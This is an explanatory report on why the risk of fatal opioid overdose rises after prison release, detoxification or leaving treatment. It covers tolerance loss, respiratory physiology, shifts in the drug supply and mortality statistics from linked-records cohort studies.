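# Recognising high-risk transition moments in conversations with people who use drugs

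## Tolerance, overdose and the moments when risk changes

Opioids are drugs such as heroin, morphine, fentanyl and methadone that relieve pain and can cause euphoria. In a fatal overdose, they slow breathing until it stops. The risk of fatal overdose rises for days or weeks after a transition, meaning a change of circumstances such as leaving prison, finishing detoxification or stopping treatment.

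In a hypothetical case that illustrates a familiar mistake, a man who injected heroin every day is arrested and spends a month in custody without opioids. On the evening of his release, he buys from the same dealer and takes the same amount as before his arrest. The dose that used to hold off withdrawal and give him a mild high now makes him unconscious within minutes, and his breathing slows and then stops. In *Expected to happen*, a set of interviews with people who had an opioid addiction and had recently left jail, one participant said most overdoses happen because "they try to do the same amount they did before they went in".

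### How opioids stop breathing

Breathing is automatic because networks of nerve cells in the brainstem, at the base of the brain, fire in a steady rhythm. The rhythm originates in a small cluster of cells called the preBötzinger complex. Opioids act on mu-opioid receptors, which are proteins on the surface of nerve cells, including those that drive breathing and those that carry pain. When an opioid binds to the receptor, it changes the flow of potassium and calcium through the cell's membrane, making the cell less likely to fire. *Pain relief but respiratory depression* (Zoccal, 2026) describes how breaths become slow, irregular and shallow, then long pauses develop, and finally breathing stops. To find out where in the brainstem this happens, Bachmutsky, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Opioids depress breathing through two small brainstem sites*, removed the receptor from chosen spots in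 mice and found that the preBötzinger complex was the critical one.

Normally, when breathing slows, carbon dioxide builds up in the blood and oxygen falls, and both changes make a person breathe harder. Opioids also weaken this reflex. The introduction to *Changes in pontine and preBötzinger/Bötzinger complex neuronal activity during remifentanil-induced respiratory depression*, a study in dogs, cites experiments in which ordinary pain-relieving doses of morphine weakened the reflex in awake volunteers. Because opioids also sedate, the person does not wake up gasping. Brain damage begins within minutes, and the heart stops soon after.

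### How tolerance builds and fades

Tolerance is the body's reduced response to a drug after repeated use. For *Changes in the development of opioid tolerance on re-exposure*, Kesten, Holder and colleagues (2022) interviewed 20 people in Bristol with experience of heroin, abstinence and relapse. One of them compared tolerance to a hot bath that stops feeling hot after a minute or two. Tolerance develops partly because receptors respond less after repeated exposure. There may also be a psychological cause, with mood sinking between doses so that each high starts and peaks lower.

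Tolerance can give a person a lot of protection against slowed breathing. *Modeling buprenorphine reduction of fentanyl-induced respiratory depression* compared fentanyl's effect on breathing in volunteers who were new to opioids and in people who had used them for a long time. The long-term users needed about 3.3 times the concentration in the blood for the same effect. If a person lost all of that tolerance, their usual dose would affect their breathing roughly as though it had tripled. This is only a rough guide, because the experiment compared two groups and did not follow anyone through a period of abstinence.

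Tolerance to a drug's different effects develops at different rates. Hill, Lyndon and colleagues (2015), in *Ethanol Reversal of Tolerance to the Respiratory Depressant Effects of Morphine*, exposed mice to morphine continuously and found that its effect on pain wore off after two days, while breathing took five days to recover. Mice given separate injections instead became tolerant to the pain relief but not to the slowed breathing. It is less certain whether people also develop tolerance to euphoria faster than to slowed breathing. The review *Endogenous opioid systems alterations in pain and opioid use disorder* treats this as established, whereas Kesten and colleagues point to a lack of experimental evidence.

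Most of the Bristol interviewees had never noticed heroin slowing their breathing, so they could not say whether they had become tolerant to that effect. They judged a dose by the high and by how long it kept withdrawal away, neither of which indicates how close someone is to an overdose.

People lose tolerance when they stop using, at a rate that varies and is hard to predict for any one person. *Cannabis use and opioid relapse* mentions in passing that patients lose tolerance within days. Kesten and colleagues found no agreed figure, but note that British guidance tells prescribers to reassess a patient who has missed five days of methadone or buprenorphine, because tolerance may already have dropped. A month in custody is much longer than that. Interviewees also felt that tolerance came back faster after each relapse, but they were describing the high, and it would be unwise to assume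 that tolerance to the drug's effect on breathing returns at the same rate.

Other drugs can also change the risk of overdose. In experiments by Hill and colleagues, an amount of alcohol too small to affect breathing by itself brought back morphine's effect on breathing in tolerant mice, but not in mice treated with methadone or buprenorphine. This difference does not show that drinking is safe for people taking methadone or buprenorphine. The European Union Drugs Agency (EUDA) reports in *Opioid-related deaths* that alcohol and benzodiazepines, which are sedatives such as diazepam, are often found alongside opioids in fatal overdoses.

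### A supply that changes while people are away

The man in the example assumed that he was buying the same drug, but in an illicit market he had no way of knowing. Dealers may add fentanyl to heroin or press it into counterfeit tablets. Fentanyl is 50 to 100 times as potent as morphine, and many people who test positive for it did not know they had taken it.

Drug strength also changes over time. In *Trends in Drug Form at Overdose Death Scenes and in Fentanyl Concentrations*, Tanz, Whitley and colleagues (2026) tracked fentanyl in the urine of Americans in addiction treatment. In the western states, the concentration fell by 59.3% between early 2023 and the third quarter of 2024, then rose by 268.4% over the next two years. Someone who went to prison there at the low point and was released in the autumn of 2026 returned to a region where patients' readings were about 3.7 times as high.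 Urine readings depend on both how much people take and how strong the drug is, but stronger drugs may explain part of the rise, because fentanyl powder was displacing counterfeit pills in the region and is generally purer.

In Europe, much of the worry is about nitazenes, a class of extremely potent synthetic opioids. *Nyt opioid bag stigning i narkodødsfald* (Fruergaard, 2026) reports that deaths related to nitazenes in Scotland rose from 76 to 247 in a year, and *Understanding Europe's drug situation in 2026* (EUDA, 2026) reports that more and more fake medicines contain them. China banned the whole class in July 2025, and another family, the orphines, began to replace it. *Beyond Nitazenes* (Moens, 2026) reports that American laboratories detected orphines in 17 cases in 2024 and 165 in 2025, though fentanyl still kills far more people in the United States. China banned the orphines too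 in October 2026. The drug a person used to take may therefore no longer be on sale, even if they remember exactly what it was.

### Prison, detoxification and the end of treatment

The World Health Organization's (WHO) *Opioid overdose* (2025) lists returning to use after a long break as a risk factor for overdose, such as after detoxification, the end of treatment or release from incarceration. Lost tolerance is common to all three, though it is probably not the whole explanation for the deaths.

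Release from prison or jail usually follows a period of enforced abstinence, but some people use drugs inside, and some receive methadone or buprenorphine there. Participants in *Expected to happen* described these medications as protection against both lost tolerance and overdose.

Detoxification, or medically managed withdrawal, ends physical dependence but does not treat the addiction. In *A Case of Fatal Overdose Following Inpatient Detoxification*, Chang, Klimas and colleagues describe a 28-year-old man in Vancouver who completed a short detoxification and went back to a shelter. Three weeks later, a bystander found him in a public bathroom without a pulse. Rescuers restarted his breathing, but he never regained consciousness and later died. He also used methamphetamine and had a prescription for a benzodiazepine, so lost tolerance may not have been the only cause, and a single case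 cannot show how often this happens.

The third transition is leaving opioid agonist treatment (OAT), the long-term prescribing of methadone or buprenorphine, which British sources call opioid substitution treatment (OST). Agonists activate receptors, so OAT maintains a person's tolerance while a steady, supervised supply holds off withdrawal. WHO (2026) renewed its strong recommendation for the treatment in April. Buprenorphine also protects people more directly, and they lose this protection when they leave. *Effect of sustained high buprenorphine plasma concentrations on fentanyl-induced respiratory depression* reports a very small trial in which opioid-tolerant patients received repeated fentanyl injections. Three of the four patients who reached the fourth injection on placebo stopped breathing for a sustained period, compared with none of the eight who reached it on buprenorphine. Tolerance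 has usually gone by the first day after prison or detoxification, but after OAT it declines over the weeks following the last dose. This often happens without any plan, because many people simply stop attending. The EUDA identifies the first four weeks after leaving as a time of especially high risk. It says the same of the first four weeks of treatment, particularly with methadone.

Naloxone, the main emergency remedy for opioid overdose, blocks the receptors that opioids activate and can restart breathing if given in time. Bystanders can use it as a nasal spray or an injection, and it has virtually no effect on a person who has taken no opioids. The signs that someone needs it are pinpoint pupils, unconsciousness and difficulty breathing. The bystander should also call an ambulance, help the person to breathe, and stay, since naloxone can wear off before the opioid does. It is of little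 use to someone who is alone, because a person who has stopped breathing cannot give it to themselves.

Harm reduction means helping people who use drugs stay safer without requiring them to stop first. It includes drug-checking services, supervised consumption rooms and handing out naloxone. It is compatible with treatment, and the same clinic may offer both.

### Why "stop now" can be dangerous advice

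Opioid withdrawal is miserable but rarely kills an otherwise healthy adult by itself, whereas withdrawal from alcohol or benzodiazepines can be fatal. Alcohol and benzodiazepines both strengthen the brain's main calming signal, and after long, heavy use the brain compensates by becoming more excitable. If the person stops suddenly, the excitability remains and may cause seizures, or delirium with confusion, fever and a racing heart. Either can kill. Seizures from alcohol withdrawal usually come within two days of the last drink. With some benzodiazepines, symptoms start later, when the person may think the worst is over.

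For this reason, doctors reduce benzodiazepines gradually and supervise people at risk of severe alcohol withdrawal. Many people who use opioids also drink or take benzodiazepines, so telling them to stop everything today could put them in hospital. Carrying on is not safe either, because the combination suppresses breathing further. They need medical help to stop. Even someone who takes only opioids will start to lose tolerance, as described above, if they stop abruptly without further treatment.

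### Reading the numbers

Researchers usually express these dangers as deaths per 100,000 person-years. They divide the number of deaths by the total years they followed people, then multiply by 100,000. One person followed for a year contributes one person-year, as do twelve people followed for a month each. Dasgupta (2026), in *Causes of the recent rise & decline in US overdose deaths*, puts the American overdose death rate at 19.5 per 100,000 residents a year by April 2026, or roughly one resident in 5,100, down from about 32 per 100,000 at its peak. The EUDA estimates that 1–2% of people who inject opioids die each year, or 1,000 to 2,000 per 100,000 person-years, but this includes deaths from every cause, so dividing one rate by the other would be a mistake.

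A rate ratio is the rate in one group or period divided by the rate in another. A cumulative risk is the share of people who die within a stated time. The two can give very different impressions of the same deaths, as an invented example shows. Suppose that 13,000 people leave prison and researchers follow all of them for four weeks, a thirteenth of a year, which gives 1,000 person-years. Ten people die of an overdose. Per 100,000 person-years, the overdose death rate is 20 in the general population, and among the released people it falls to 250 later in the year.

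| Figure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mortality rate | 10 deaths ÷ 1,000 person-years | 1,000 per 100,000 person-years |
| Rate ratio against the general population | 1,000 ÷ 20 | 50 |
| Rate ratio against the same people later | 1,000 ÷ 250 | 4 |
| Cumulative risk over four weeks | 10 ÷ 13,000 | 0.08%, about 1 in 1,300 |

"Fifty times the risk" and "1,299 out of 1,300 survive the month" are both correct. The ratio of 50 is so high partly because most of the general population never uses opioids. It combines the danger of having just left prison with the danger of using opioids at all, and the ratio of 4 comes closer to isolating the danger of having just left prison. The same caution applies to real figures. *A conceptual model for understanding post-release opioid-related overdose risk* (Joudrey, Khan and colleagues, 2019) cites a 129-fold risk of overdose in the two weeks after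 release in Washington State, which is also relative to the general population. Small counts need care too, because when a figure rests on ten deaths, chance alone could easily have produced six or fifteen.

### Why people ask an assistant

A person at one of these moments may be asking a general-purpose chatbot, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, instead of a doctor. Joudrey and colleagues note that people who feel stigmatised, especially in health care settings, may avoid care except in emergencies. *Patients Are Seeking Illicit Drug Advice from AI*, by Julia Etkin and Vincent Joralemon for the Petrie-Flom Center, reports that harm reduction organisations see people asking chatbots about drugs because they are too ashamed to ask a clinician, though it does not say how many. The questions it describes concern mixing substances, managing withdrawal and avoiding overdose, and the safe answer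 to any of them may depend on whether the person has just left prison, detoxification or treatment.

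## Linked records of deaths after release from prison

The best measurements of the risk of death after release come from records that governments keep for other reasons. Prison services record the date each person leaves, and death registries record the date and cause of each death. Researchers link the two and calculate the death rate for each period after release. Some also link drug treatment records, which show which prisoners had a known opioid problem. The linked data cover nearly everyone released, including people who would never answer a survey, and are large enough to track deaths week by week even though they are rare.

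Prison and death records are simple to match if both contain the same identity number. Otherwise, software compares names, dates of birth and sex to estimate how likely it is that two entries belong to the same person. A false match adds a death that never happened. Real deaths can be missed if the software fails to match the records or if the person dies in another state or country. Researchers also have to account for people who go back to prison, since they cannot die of an overdose in the community while in custody. They usually stop counting a person's time at risk on the day of return. Cooper, Onyeka and colleagues (2023), in *Record linkage studies of drug-related deaths among adults*, found 45 studies of this kind from the decade to September 2021, of which only 27 took time back in custody into account.

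### The largest study: eight countries, 1.5 million people

The Mortality After Release from Incarceration Consortium (MARIC) brings together research teams that had each already linked prison and death records. Its main results appear in *Rates and causes of death after release from incarceration*, a paper led by Borschmann and Kinner and published in *The Lancet* in 2024. The paper uses cohorts that included everyone released and excludes cohorts limited to people with a particular illness or offence. The 18 cohorts cover 1,471,526 people released between 1980 and 2018 in Australia, Brazil, Canada, New Zealand, Norway, Scotland, Sweden and the United States. Each team ran the same analysis on its own data and sent totals to a central team, which pooled the rates.

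The all-cause death rate in days 2–7 after release was 1,612 per 100,000 person-years, 1.5 times the rate in the second week and twice the rate in weeks three and four. It fell to 737 after the first year. Alcohol and drug poisoning, which includes drugs other than opioids, accounted for 657 deaths per 100,000 person-years in days 2–7, followed by suicide at 135 and cardiovascular disease at 71. Poisoning was the only cause whose rate peaked in the first week.

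Multiplying the poisoning rate by the fraction of a year that six days make up gives the cumulative risk:

657 × 6 ÷ 365.25 ≈ 10.8 per 100,000 people

That is about 11 deaths for every 100,000 people released, or 1 in 9,300. The same calculation for deaths from all causes gives about 1 in 3,800. The uncertainty range for the poisoning rate is wide, from 332 to 1,076, so the risk of fatal poisoning could be between about 1 in 18,000 and 1 in 5,700.

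The average also combines places with different rates. In days 2–7 the all-cause rate was 2,762 in the European cohorts and 934 in the American ones, though after a year the regions no longer differed measurably. Borschmann and Kinner suggest that the United States imprisons people for less serious reasons, so people released there are on average less ill than prisoners elsewhere. In the single Brazilian cohort, poisoning killed few people at any time after release, and violence was the main danger.

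In MARIC, 97% of the overdose deaths (14,671 of 15,106) came more than four weeks after release, but the risk was still higher than average in the first four weeks. The study followed people for about seven years on average, so those weeks made up only around 1% of the follow-up but contained nearly 3% of the overdose deaths, between two and three times their share. The 97% probably also includes some deaths that came days after a later release, because the main analysis counted time from each person's first release in the records. When the team restarted the count at every release, the all-cause death rate in days 2–7 was higher, at 2,460, although the difference could have been due to chance. Even so, a programme that helped people only in the first month after release would miss most fatal overdoses.

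### Why MARIC starts on the second day

Earlier studies had found a sharp spike in deaths on the day of release. MARIC's raw data also contained one, with a rate of 4,036 per 100,000 person-years on day 1, but much of it was probably a clerical error. When a prisoner dies in custody, the prison closes the file, and some systems then show the date of death as a release date. Once that file is linked to the death register, the person appears to have died on the day they were released.

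Only ten of the 18 cohorts had records that distinguished deaths in custody from deaths outside, so the main analysis began with the first full day after release, labelled day 2. In those ten cohorts, the death rate on the day of release (day 1) was 826.

MARIC removed an exaggerated spike on the first day, but the danger on that day remains poorly measured, and the evidence does not show that it is safe. The estimate of 826 is based on so few deaths that the true rate could be anywhere from zero to 3,455. An Australian study of people who had at some time entered OAT, which Cooper and colleagues tabulate, recorded only three drug deaths on the first day, at a rate close to that of the first week as a whole. The Prisons and Probation Ombudsman counted more drug-related deaths within a day of release than on any other day. It investigates individual deaths in England and Wales, so it is unlikely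 to mistake a death in custody for a release.

### England, where the treatment register adds detail

MARIC could not separate people who used opioids from everyone else. *Prison leavers in substance misuse treatment*, published by the UK Department of Health and Social Care in April 2026, could do so because it linked England's prison, drug treatment and death registers for the first time. The prison and treatment registers share a prisoner number, so matching between them was reliable. Matching to the death register was partly probabilistic, and the analysts later found some false matches, which they removed where they could.

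The study counts each stay in prison as a separate spell, so a person imprisoned three times appears three times. It covers 270,113 spells by 155,235 people between August 2018 and December 2022. Within four weeks of release, 293 people died, 182 of them from drug-related causes.

| Days after release | Drug-related deaths | Other deaths | Drug-related deaths per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–7 | 101 | 41 | 12.6 |
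| 8–14 | 38 | 28 | 5.4 |
| 15–21 | 24 | 21 | 3.4 |
| 22–28 | 19 | 21 | 2.7 |

The first row covers eight days because it includes the day of release. Even so, it had 4.7 times as many drug-related deaths per day as the last row. Part of this fall was due to people going back to prison rather than regaining tolerance. By the end of the four weeks, nearly 14% of people were back in prison, as were almost 20% of those whom prison services had treated for opiates (the usual British word for heroin and similar drugs). The group still at liberty in week four was therefore smaller and included somewhat fewer people who used opioids. Adjusting only for the smaller numbers would leave a ratio of about four.

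Of the people in treatment for opiates in prison, 0.21% (about 1 in 480) died within four weeks of release, compared with 0.06% (about 1 in 1,700) of those with no treatment record. Within the opiate group, people who had ever injected had 2.28 times the risk of those who had not, and people who received OAT on their last day in prison had about half the risk of those who did not.

The risk of death was also 37% lower after prison spells shorter than eight weeks than after longer ones. This is consistent with tolerance fading over time in prison, and the analysts had adjusted for people on short stays leaving with OAT more often. But the comparison groups together everyone who stayed under eight weeks, so it doesn't show whether a few days in prison is safer than a month. These short stays made up just over half of the opiate-treatment spells in the comparison.

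### Why 1 in 480 and 1 in 9,300 are both right

The English figure is nearly twenty times as high as MARIC's, but much of the gap exists because the two figures count different things.

| Who | Period after release | Deaths counted | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| MARIC, everyone released | Days 2–7 | Alcohol and drug poisoning | 1 in 9,300 |
| MARIC, everyone released | Days 2–7 | All causes | 1 in 3,800 |
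| England, all spells | Four weeks | Drug-related | 1 in 1,500 |
| England, all spells | Four weeks | All causes | 1 in 920 |
| England, in treatment for opiates | Four weeks | Drug-related | 1 in 650 |
| England, in treatment for opiates | Four weeks | All causes | 1 in 480 |

MARIC's figure of 1 in 9,300 covers one type of death over six days. Scaling down MARIC's first-week rate for later weeks by the ratios given above gives an estimate that about 0.08% of the people in it, or roughly 1 in 1,300, died of any cause within the first four weeks. This is about seven times the first figure because it covers a longer period and more causes of death.

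The remaining difference is a factor of a little under three, mainly because the figures include different groups of people. Most people who leave prison do not use opioids and have almost no chance of dying of an opioid overdose. MARIC's denominator includes all of them, while the English opiate group leaves them out. Two Australian studies in the tables of Cooper and colleagues show the same effect over a shorter period. In the first two weeks after release, the drug-related death rate was about 1,140 per 100,000 person-years among everyone released in Queensland, and 2,000 among people who had at some time entered OAT. The two studies cover different years and populations, so the size of the difference is only a rough guide.

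Place and period also affect the figures. MARIC's pooled figure includes data from Brazil, and its records end in 2018, when the English records begin. All people leaving English prisons, including those who didn't use drugs, had a higher risk in the first four weeks after release than MARIC's average.

For someone who used heroin before going to prison, the English opiate group is a much closer match than MARIC's average. But the group's figure is still an average that includes people who left prison with or without OAT, and people who never used again as well as those who used on the first evening.

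### Ratios from 8 to 56

Much of the literature reports a standardised mortality ratio rather than a rate or a risk. This is the number of observed deaths divided by the number expected if the group died at the same rate as people of the same age and sex in the general population. Cooper and colleagues pooled the four studies that reported this ratio for drug-related deaths in the first two weeks after release, and got 27. A journalist could fairly write the headline "27 times more likely to die from drugs".

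The four studies do not agree with each other:

| Place | Ratio, first two weeks | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| New York City | 8.0 | 5.2–11.8 |
| Philadelphia | 36.9 | 29.9–43.9 |
| North Carolina (opioid deaths only) | 40.5 | 29.7–51.3 |
| Ontario | 56.0 | 15.3–143.4 |

The Ontario estimate is imprecise enough to be compatible with the figures for Philadelphia and North Carolina, but the New York estimate is not. The 129-fold risk in Washington State that Joudrey and colleagues cite is far above all four. Because the results differ so much, the pooled ratio of 27 (interval 13 to 55) summarises a wide spread of results and does not estimate any one quantity. The pooled ratios for later periods show how fragile the method is. They drop to 10 for the third and fourth weeks, then rise to 16 for the first year as a whole. This pattern would make no sense for a single group of people,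 and it arises because a different small set of studies supplied each figure.

The results differ partly because the studies use different definitions. The North Carolina study counted opioid deaths, while the New York study counted all drug-related deaths, and the studies differ in how they treat people who return to custody. The populations also differ. New York's cohort left city jails, which hold many people briefly and for minor charges, but Philadelphia's cohort also left city jails, and its ratio was more than four times as high as New York's.

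Ratios to the general population also make it hard to compare men with women. For opioid deaths in the year after release, a Massachusetts study in the same review found a ratio of 92 for women and 23 for men, although more men had died (87, against 39 women). The ratio for women was higher largely because women in the general population rarely die of opioids. MARIC, which compared death rates directly, found no significant difference between men and women in deaths from poisoning.

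Ratios like these are more useful for helping a health service decide where to focus than for telling a particular person about their own risk. Even in the English opiate group, more than 99.7% of people were alive four weeks after release.

### The overdoses that people survive

Deaths are only part of the harm. *Fatal and non-fatal opioid overdose risk following release from prison* linked the usual prison and death records in Oregon to hospital records and claims from Medicaid, the American public insurance scheme for people on low incomes. Among the 18,258 people released between 2014 and 2017, the researchers counted 579 opioid overdoses by the end of 2018, with some people overdosing more than once. Sixty-five of the overdoses, about one in nine, were fatal.

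In the first two weeks after release, the combined rate of fatal and non-fatal overdoses was 2,287 per 100,000 person-years, compared with 1,086 over the whole period. This is about one overdose in those two weeks for every 1,100 people released. The true number must be higher, because when a friend gives naloxone and nobody calls an ambulance, the overdose doesn't appear in hospital or insurance records.

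The strongest predictor of overdose was a need for drug treatment that the prison had recorded, which was associated with 2.6 times the risk after adjustment for other factors. A recorded need for mental health treatment was associated with about 1.5 times the risk. Women overdosed more often than men, but the difference was no longer significant after adjustment for mental health and drug treatment needs.

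People released from prison in Massachusetts fared far worse in the same years. *Rates of Opioid Overdose Among Racial and Ethnic Minority Individuals* followed 10,920 people released between 2014 and 2019 and found that within a year 6.8% had a non-fatal opioid overdose and 1.3%, or about 1 in 77, had a fatal one. In Oregon, the 65 deaths were 0.4% of the cohort, despite a follow-up of up to five years. The drug supply is a likely reason, since fentanyl took over the heroin market in New England years before it reached the West Coast. In Massachusetts, White people had by far the highest rate of non-fatal overdose throughout, but the rate among Black people more than quadrupled over the study period, so an estimate of who is at risk can go out of date within a few years.

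### The latest counts

The English linked records stop in 2022, and newer figures for England and Wales are less detailed. *Reducing deaths among prison leavers* (2026), by Nacro, a charity that works with people leaving prison, counts 2,447 people who died within a year of release between 2019 and 2025, and links 40% of the deaths to drugs. Compared with people released in 2019/20, someone leaving prison now is 72% more likely to die within two weeks and 28% more likely to die within a year. Death rates peaked during the pandemic and have not returned to their earlier level. The figures come from Ministry of Justice statistics, according to Drink and Drugs News' *Forty per cent of deaths within a year of leaving prison*.

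A rise of 72% is large, but the baseline risk is small. In the English linked records, 208 of the 270,113 spells ended in a death within two weeks of release, or 1 in 1,300. A 72% rise would bring that risk to about 1 in 750.

Other counts also suggest an increase, but they don't establish its size. The ombudsman opened investigations into 73 deaths within two weeks of release in 2024–25, 20 more than the year before, according to the Prisoners' Advice Service's *Prisons and Probation Annual Report Shows 35% Increase in Investigations into Deaths* (2025). Such totals rise when more people leave prison, even if each person's risk stays the same. They also depend on which deaths are included. *Mortality after prison release in England and Wales, 2019-2021* (Shorter, Adamson and colleagues, 2025) covers 1,511 deaths in three years because it includes everyone who died under supervision after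 release, however long they had been out. Drug poisoning played a part in more than a third of deaths among supervised prison leavers in Wales, according to Nation.Cymru's *Report questions support for Welsh prison leavers as homelessness rises* (2026), and Cardiff University's *Higher proportion of drug overdose deaths among prison leavers in Wales* (2026) reports that this share is higher than in England.

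The change has been steeper in Canada, where the death rate among recently incarcerated adults in five provinces more than doubled between 2016 and 2023, according to a Statistics Canada study reported in *Death rate more than doubled among recently incarcerated adults in five provinces* (Murray, 2026). MARIC's rates, from releases up to 2018, may therefore be too low for some places today. However, after 12 years without a fall, the death rate from drug poisoning across England and Wales dropped in 2025, according to *Drug poisoning deaths fall in England and Wales for first time* (Bone, 2026). It is not yet clear whether the rate has also fallen among people leaving prison.

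### Cause, substance and knowledge

Linked records show when people die much better than they show why. The poorer health of people who go to prison cannot by itself explain the high death rate just after release, because the rate among the same people falls within weeks. On the day of release, a person may have low tolerance, nowhere to sleep, no prescription, a changed drug supply and old friends who want to celebrate. The registers record the release date but nothing that would separate the effects of these circumstances.

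McGhee (2026), in *What does linked administrative data tell us about mortality risk*, followed 35,331 people in Scotland who had entered drug treatment between 2012 and 2015. About 10% had died by 2020, whether or not they had been in contact with the justice system. Unstable housing and being out of work and education were more closely tied to death than justice contact was. These findings are compatible with the first-week peak, because the study looked at any contact with the justice system and at deaths over several years, and a few dangerous weeks would barely show in such totals. They suggest that much of the longer-term risk comes from the circumstances people return to and would exist without a prison sentence.

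The records also contain little information about what people took. Death certificates can list the type of drug. In North Carolina, heroin appeared in 21 of the 54 opioid deaths in the first two weeks after release, while fentanyl and similar drugs appeared in three. Those deaths date from 2000 to 2016, mostly before fentanyl dominated the American supply. Certificates don't record the amount taken or how it compared with what the person used before prison, so nobody can tell from the register whether someone died because they returned to their old dose or because they took a cautious dose that turned out to be fentanyl.

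Prison treatment records also leave out some people at risk. The percentages in the English report imply that about 57 of the 182 drug-related deaths followed prison spells with no record of drug treatment. The Department of Health and Social Care takes this as a sign that prisons do not always identify who needs help. Some of those who died may have hidden their drug use from prison staff, and others may have started using only after release.

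Borschmann and Kinner had no information about what happened between release and death, so their data cannot show whether a person understood that their tolerance had dropped, whether anyone had warned them, or whether someone nearby had naloxone. A register also cannot reliably distinguish an accident from a suicide when the only evidence is a body and a toxicology result.

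## Cohort studies of overdose after detoxification and residential treatment

Deaths after release from prison cannot be used to isolate the effect of lost tolerance, because so much else changes on the day of release. Detoxification should be a cleaner test, because it usually takes only days and many patients then return to much the same life. The idea that finishing treatment might be more dangerous than abandoning it comes from a small study in south London.

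### Three deaths in London

Strang, McCambridge and colleagues (2003), in *Loss of tolerance and overdose mortality after inpatient opiate detoxification*, recruited 137 consecutive patients whose detoxification was part of a 28-day inpatient programme. Five died within a year of discharge. The researchers interviewed 103 of the survivors, on average almost nine months after discharge, and confirmed from records that the remaining 29 were alive. They grouped the patients by how far each had got through the programme before leaving.

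| Group | Stage reached | Patients | Overdose deaths within four months | Other deaths within a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Still tolerant | Left before finishing detoxification | 43 | 0 | 0 |
| Reduced tolerance | Finished detoxification, left the programme early | 57 | 0 | 1 |
| Lost tolerance | Finished both | 37 | 3 | 1 |

All three overdose deaths were among the 37 patients who had done everything the unit asked of them. If three deaths fell at random among 137 people, the chance that all of them would land in that group is:

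37/137 × 36/136 × 35/135 ≈ 0.019

That is about 1 in 54, which is only just statistically significant by the usual test. If one of the three men had dropped out a week earlier, a cluster at least as strong as the one left would arise by chance about 18% of the time. Three deaths among 37 people is a risk of 8%, but the true risk could be anywhere from about 2% to 22%. The absence of overdose deaths among the other 100 patients doesn't show that leaving early is safe. If their true risk had been 3%, there would still have been a 1 in 20 chance of seeing none.

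The five men who died also differed from the other patients in ways unrelated to finishing the programme. Before admission, they were more likely to live alone, which is dangerous at any level of tolerance, and they had been taking more methadone and using heroin less often. Based on earlier research, Strang and colleagues would have expected one overdose death in a group this size, so the argument depends on two extra deaths and which group of patients they occurred in. Four months is also long enough for someone who has returned to daily use to regain tolerance, so lost tolerance can explain the deaths only if the men had stayed off heroin for most of that time or used it occasionally.

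Strang and colleagues saw no sensible explanation for the pattern other than lost tolerance, and wrote that the study urgently needed replication.

### Detoxification and what follows it in Massachusetts

Much larger samples come from Massachusetts, where the Public Health Data Warehouse links treatment and death records for nearly all residents. Three cohorts drawn from it cover overlapping years and must include many of the same people, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between cohorts from three separate states would be.

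*Opioid overdose and inpatient care for substance use disorder care in Massachusetts* followed people who entered inpatient detoxification between 2013 and 2015. The Recovery Research Institute's summary of the same cohort, *Navigating inpatient care with opioid use disorder*, reports 81,519 admissions, typically lasting three to seven days. After 76% of admissions, the patient received no further inpatient care before the next detoxification or the end of the records. Another detoxification eventually followed 61% of admissions.

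The patients had 7,624 overdoses, 287 of them fatal. Those who left after detoxification alone overdosed at a rate of 17,300 per 100,000 person-years, compared with 5,900 to 6,600 for those who left after a further inpatient stay. Some of this gap must come from differences between the patients, since people who accept a place in further care and stay for weeks or months may have milder problems or more support at home. The researchers did not adjust for the severity of addiction and did not know who was receiving medication as an outpatient. Detoxification alone preceded 77% of the fatal overdoses, but this is weak evidence of a higher risk of death because it also made up 76% of the admissions.

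The highest rate, 55,100 overdoses per 100,000 person-years, was among people waiting to move from detoxification to the next stage of care. Waits between stages averaged about 15 days, and at that rate there would be one overdose for every 44 people waiting. The difference between this rate and the rate of 17,300 doesn't show that accepting a further place is riskier than going home, because the two rates cover different periods. The wait includes only the first days or weeks after detoxification, whereas the rate of 17,300 is an average over a much longer period that includes months with fewer overdoses. About a fifth of all overdoses in the cohort came within 14 days of a discharge. Some people may also have accepted a place because they had just overdosed.

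Walley, Lodi and colleagues (2020) studied deaths in the second cohort. Recovery Research Institute's *Life after detox* reports that the cohort included 61,819 detoxifications among 30,681 people between 2012 and 2014, with up to a year of follow-up. The researchers classified each month by the care the person received that month. "Medication" here means methadone, buprenorphine or naltrexone, which blocks opioid receptors without activating them.

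| Care received that month | Deaths from all causes per 100,000 person-years | Opioid-related deaths per 100,000 person-years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,040 | 1,420 |
| Residential treatment only | 1,270 | 1,060 |
| Medication only | 810 | 520 |

A month counted as treated if it included at least one day of treatment. Someone who died on the third day after detoxification, with an appointment booked for the fifth, therefore counted as untreated, and such deaths make treatment look more protective than it is. The benefit of residential treatment also seems to depend on the person still being in it. When the researchers included the month after treatment ended, the opioid-related death rate was 750 for medication, 1,260 for residential treatment and 1,350 for no treatment, and the last two were too close to tell apart.

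*Patterns and Predictors of Heroin Use, Remission, and Psychiatric Health*, which followed Australians with heroin dependence for 18 to 20 years, links detoxification to less heroin use in the short term but worse outcomes in the long term. This does not show that detoxification caused the worse outcomes, because people who keep returning to heroin also keep returning to detoxification. The researchers concluded that detoxification works as a way into further treatment, not as a treatment by itself.

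### Buprenorphine or naltrexone after detoxification

*Buprenorphine-naloxone vs extended-release naltrexone following opioid withdrawal treatment* (Hsu, Lodi and colleagues, 2026), the third and most recent cohort study, covers 106,052 discharges from detoxification in Massachusetts between 2014 and 2018. These involved 36,752 people, an average of nearly three discharges each. Within 28 days, patients started buprenorphine after 13.4% of discharges and long-acting injected naltrexone after 4.5%. After more than four in five discharges, they started neither medication in that time.

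Buprenorphine protects people by maintaining some opioid tolerance, while naltrexone blocks other opioids but lets tolerance fade. If a patient doesn't return for the next naltrexone injection, the block wears off and they no longer have tolerance to protect them.

Patients and doctors chose the medication, so the groups may have differed from the start. Hsu and colleagues used a method called target trial emulation to address this. They took the protocol of an earlier randomised trial of the same two medications, selected the discharges that would have qualified for it, and weighted the patients so that the groups matched on recorded characteristics. Weighting cannot correct for differences that were not recorded, such as how determined someone was to stop using.

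Over 24 weeks, 11.6% of the buprenorphine group and 13.9% of the naltrexone group had a non-fatal overdose. If the medication caused the whole difference, one fewer person would have a non-fatal overdose for every 43 who started buprenorphine instead of naltrexone. In each group, 1.4% died of any cause. The equal death rates don't establish that the medications prevent death equally well, because the results are compatible with a difference of up to 0.4 percentage points either way. If buprenorphine reduced deaths by the same proportion as non-fatal overdoses, the difference would be about 0.2 points.

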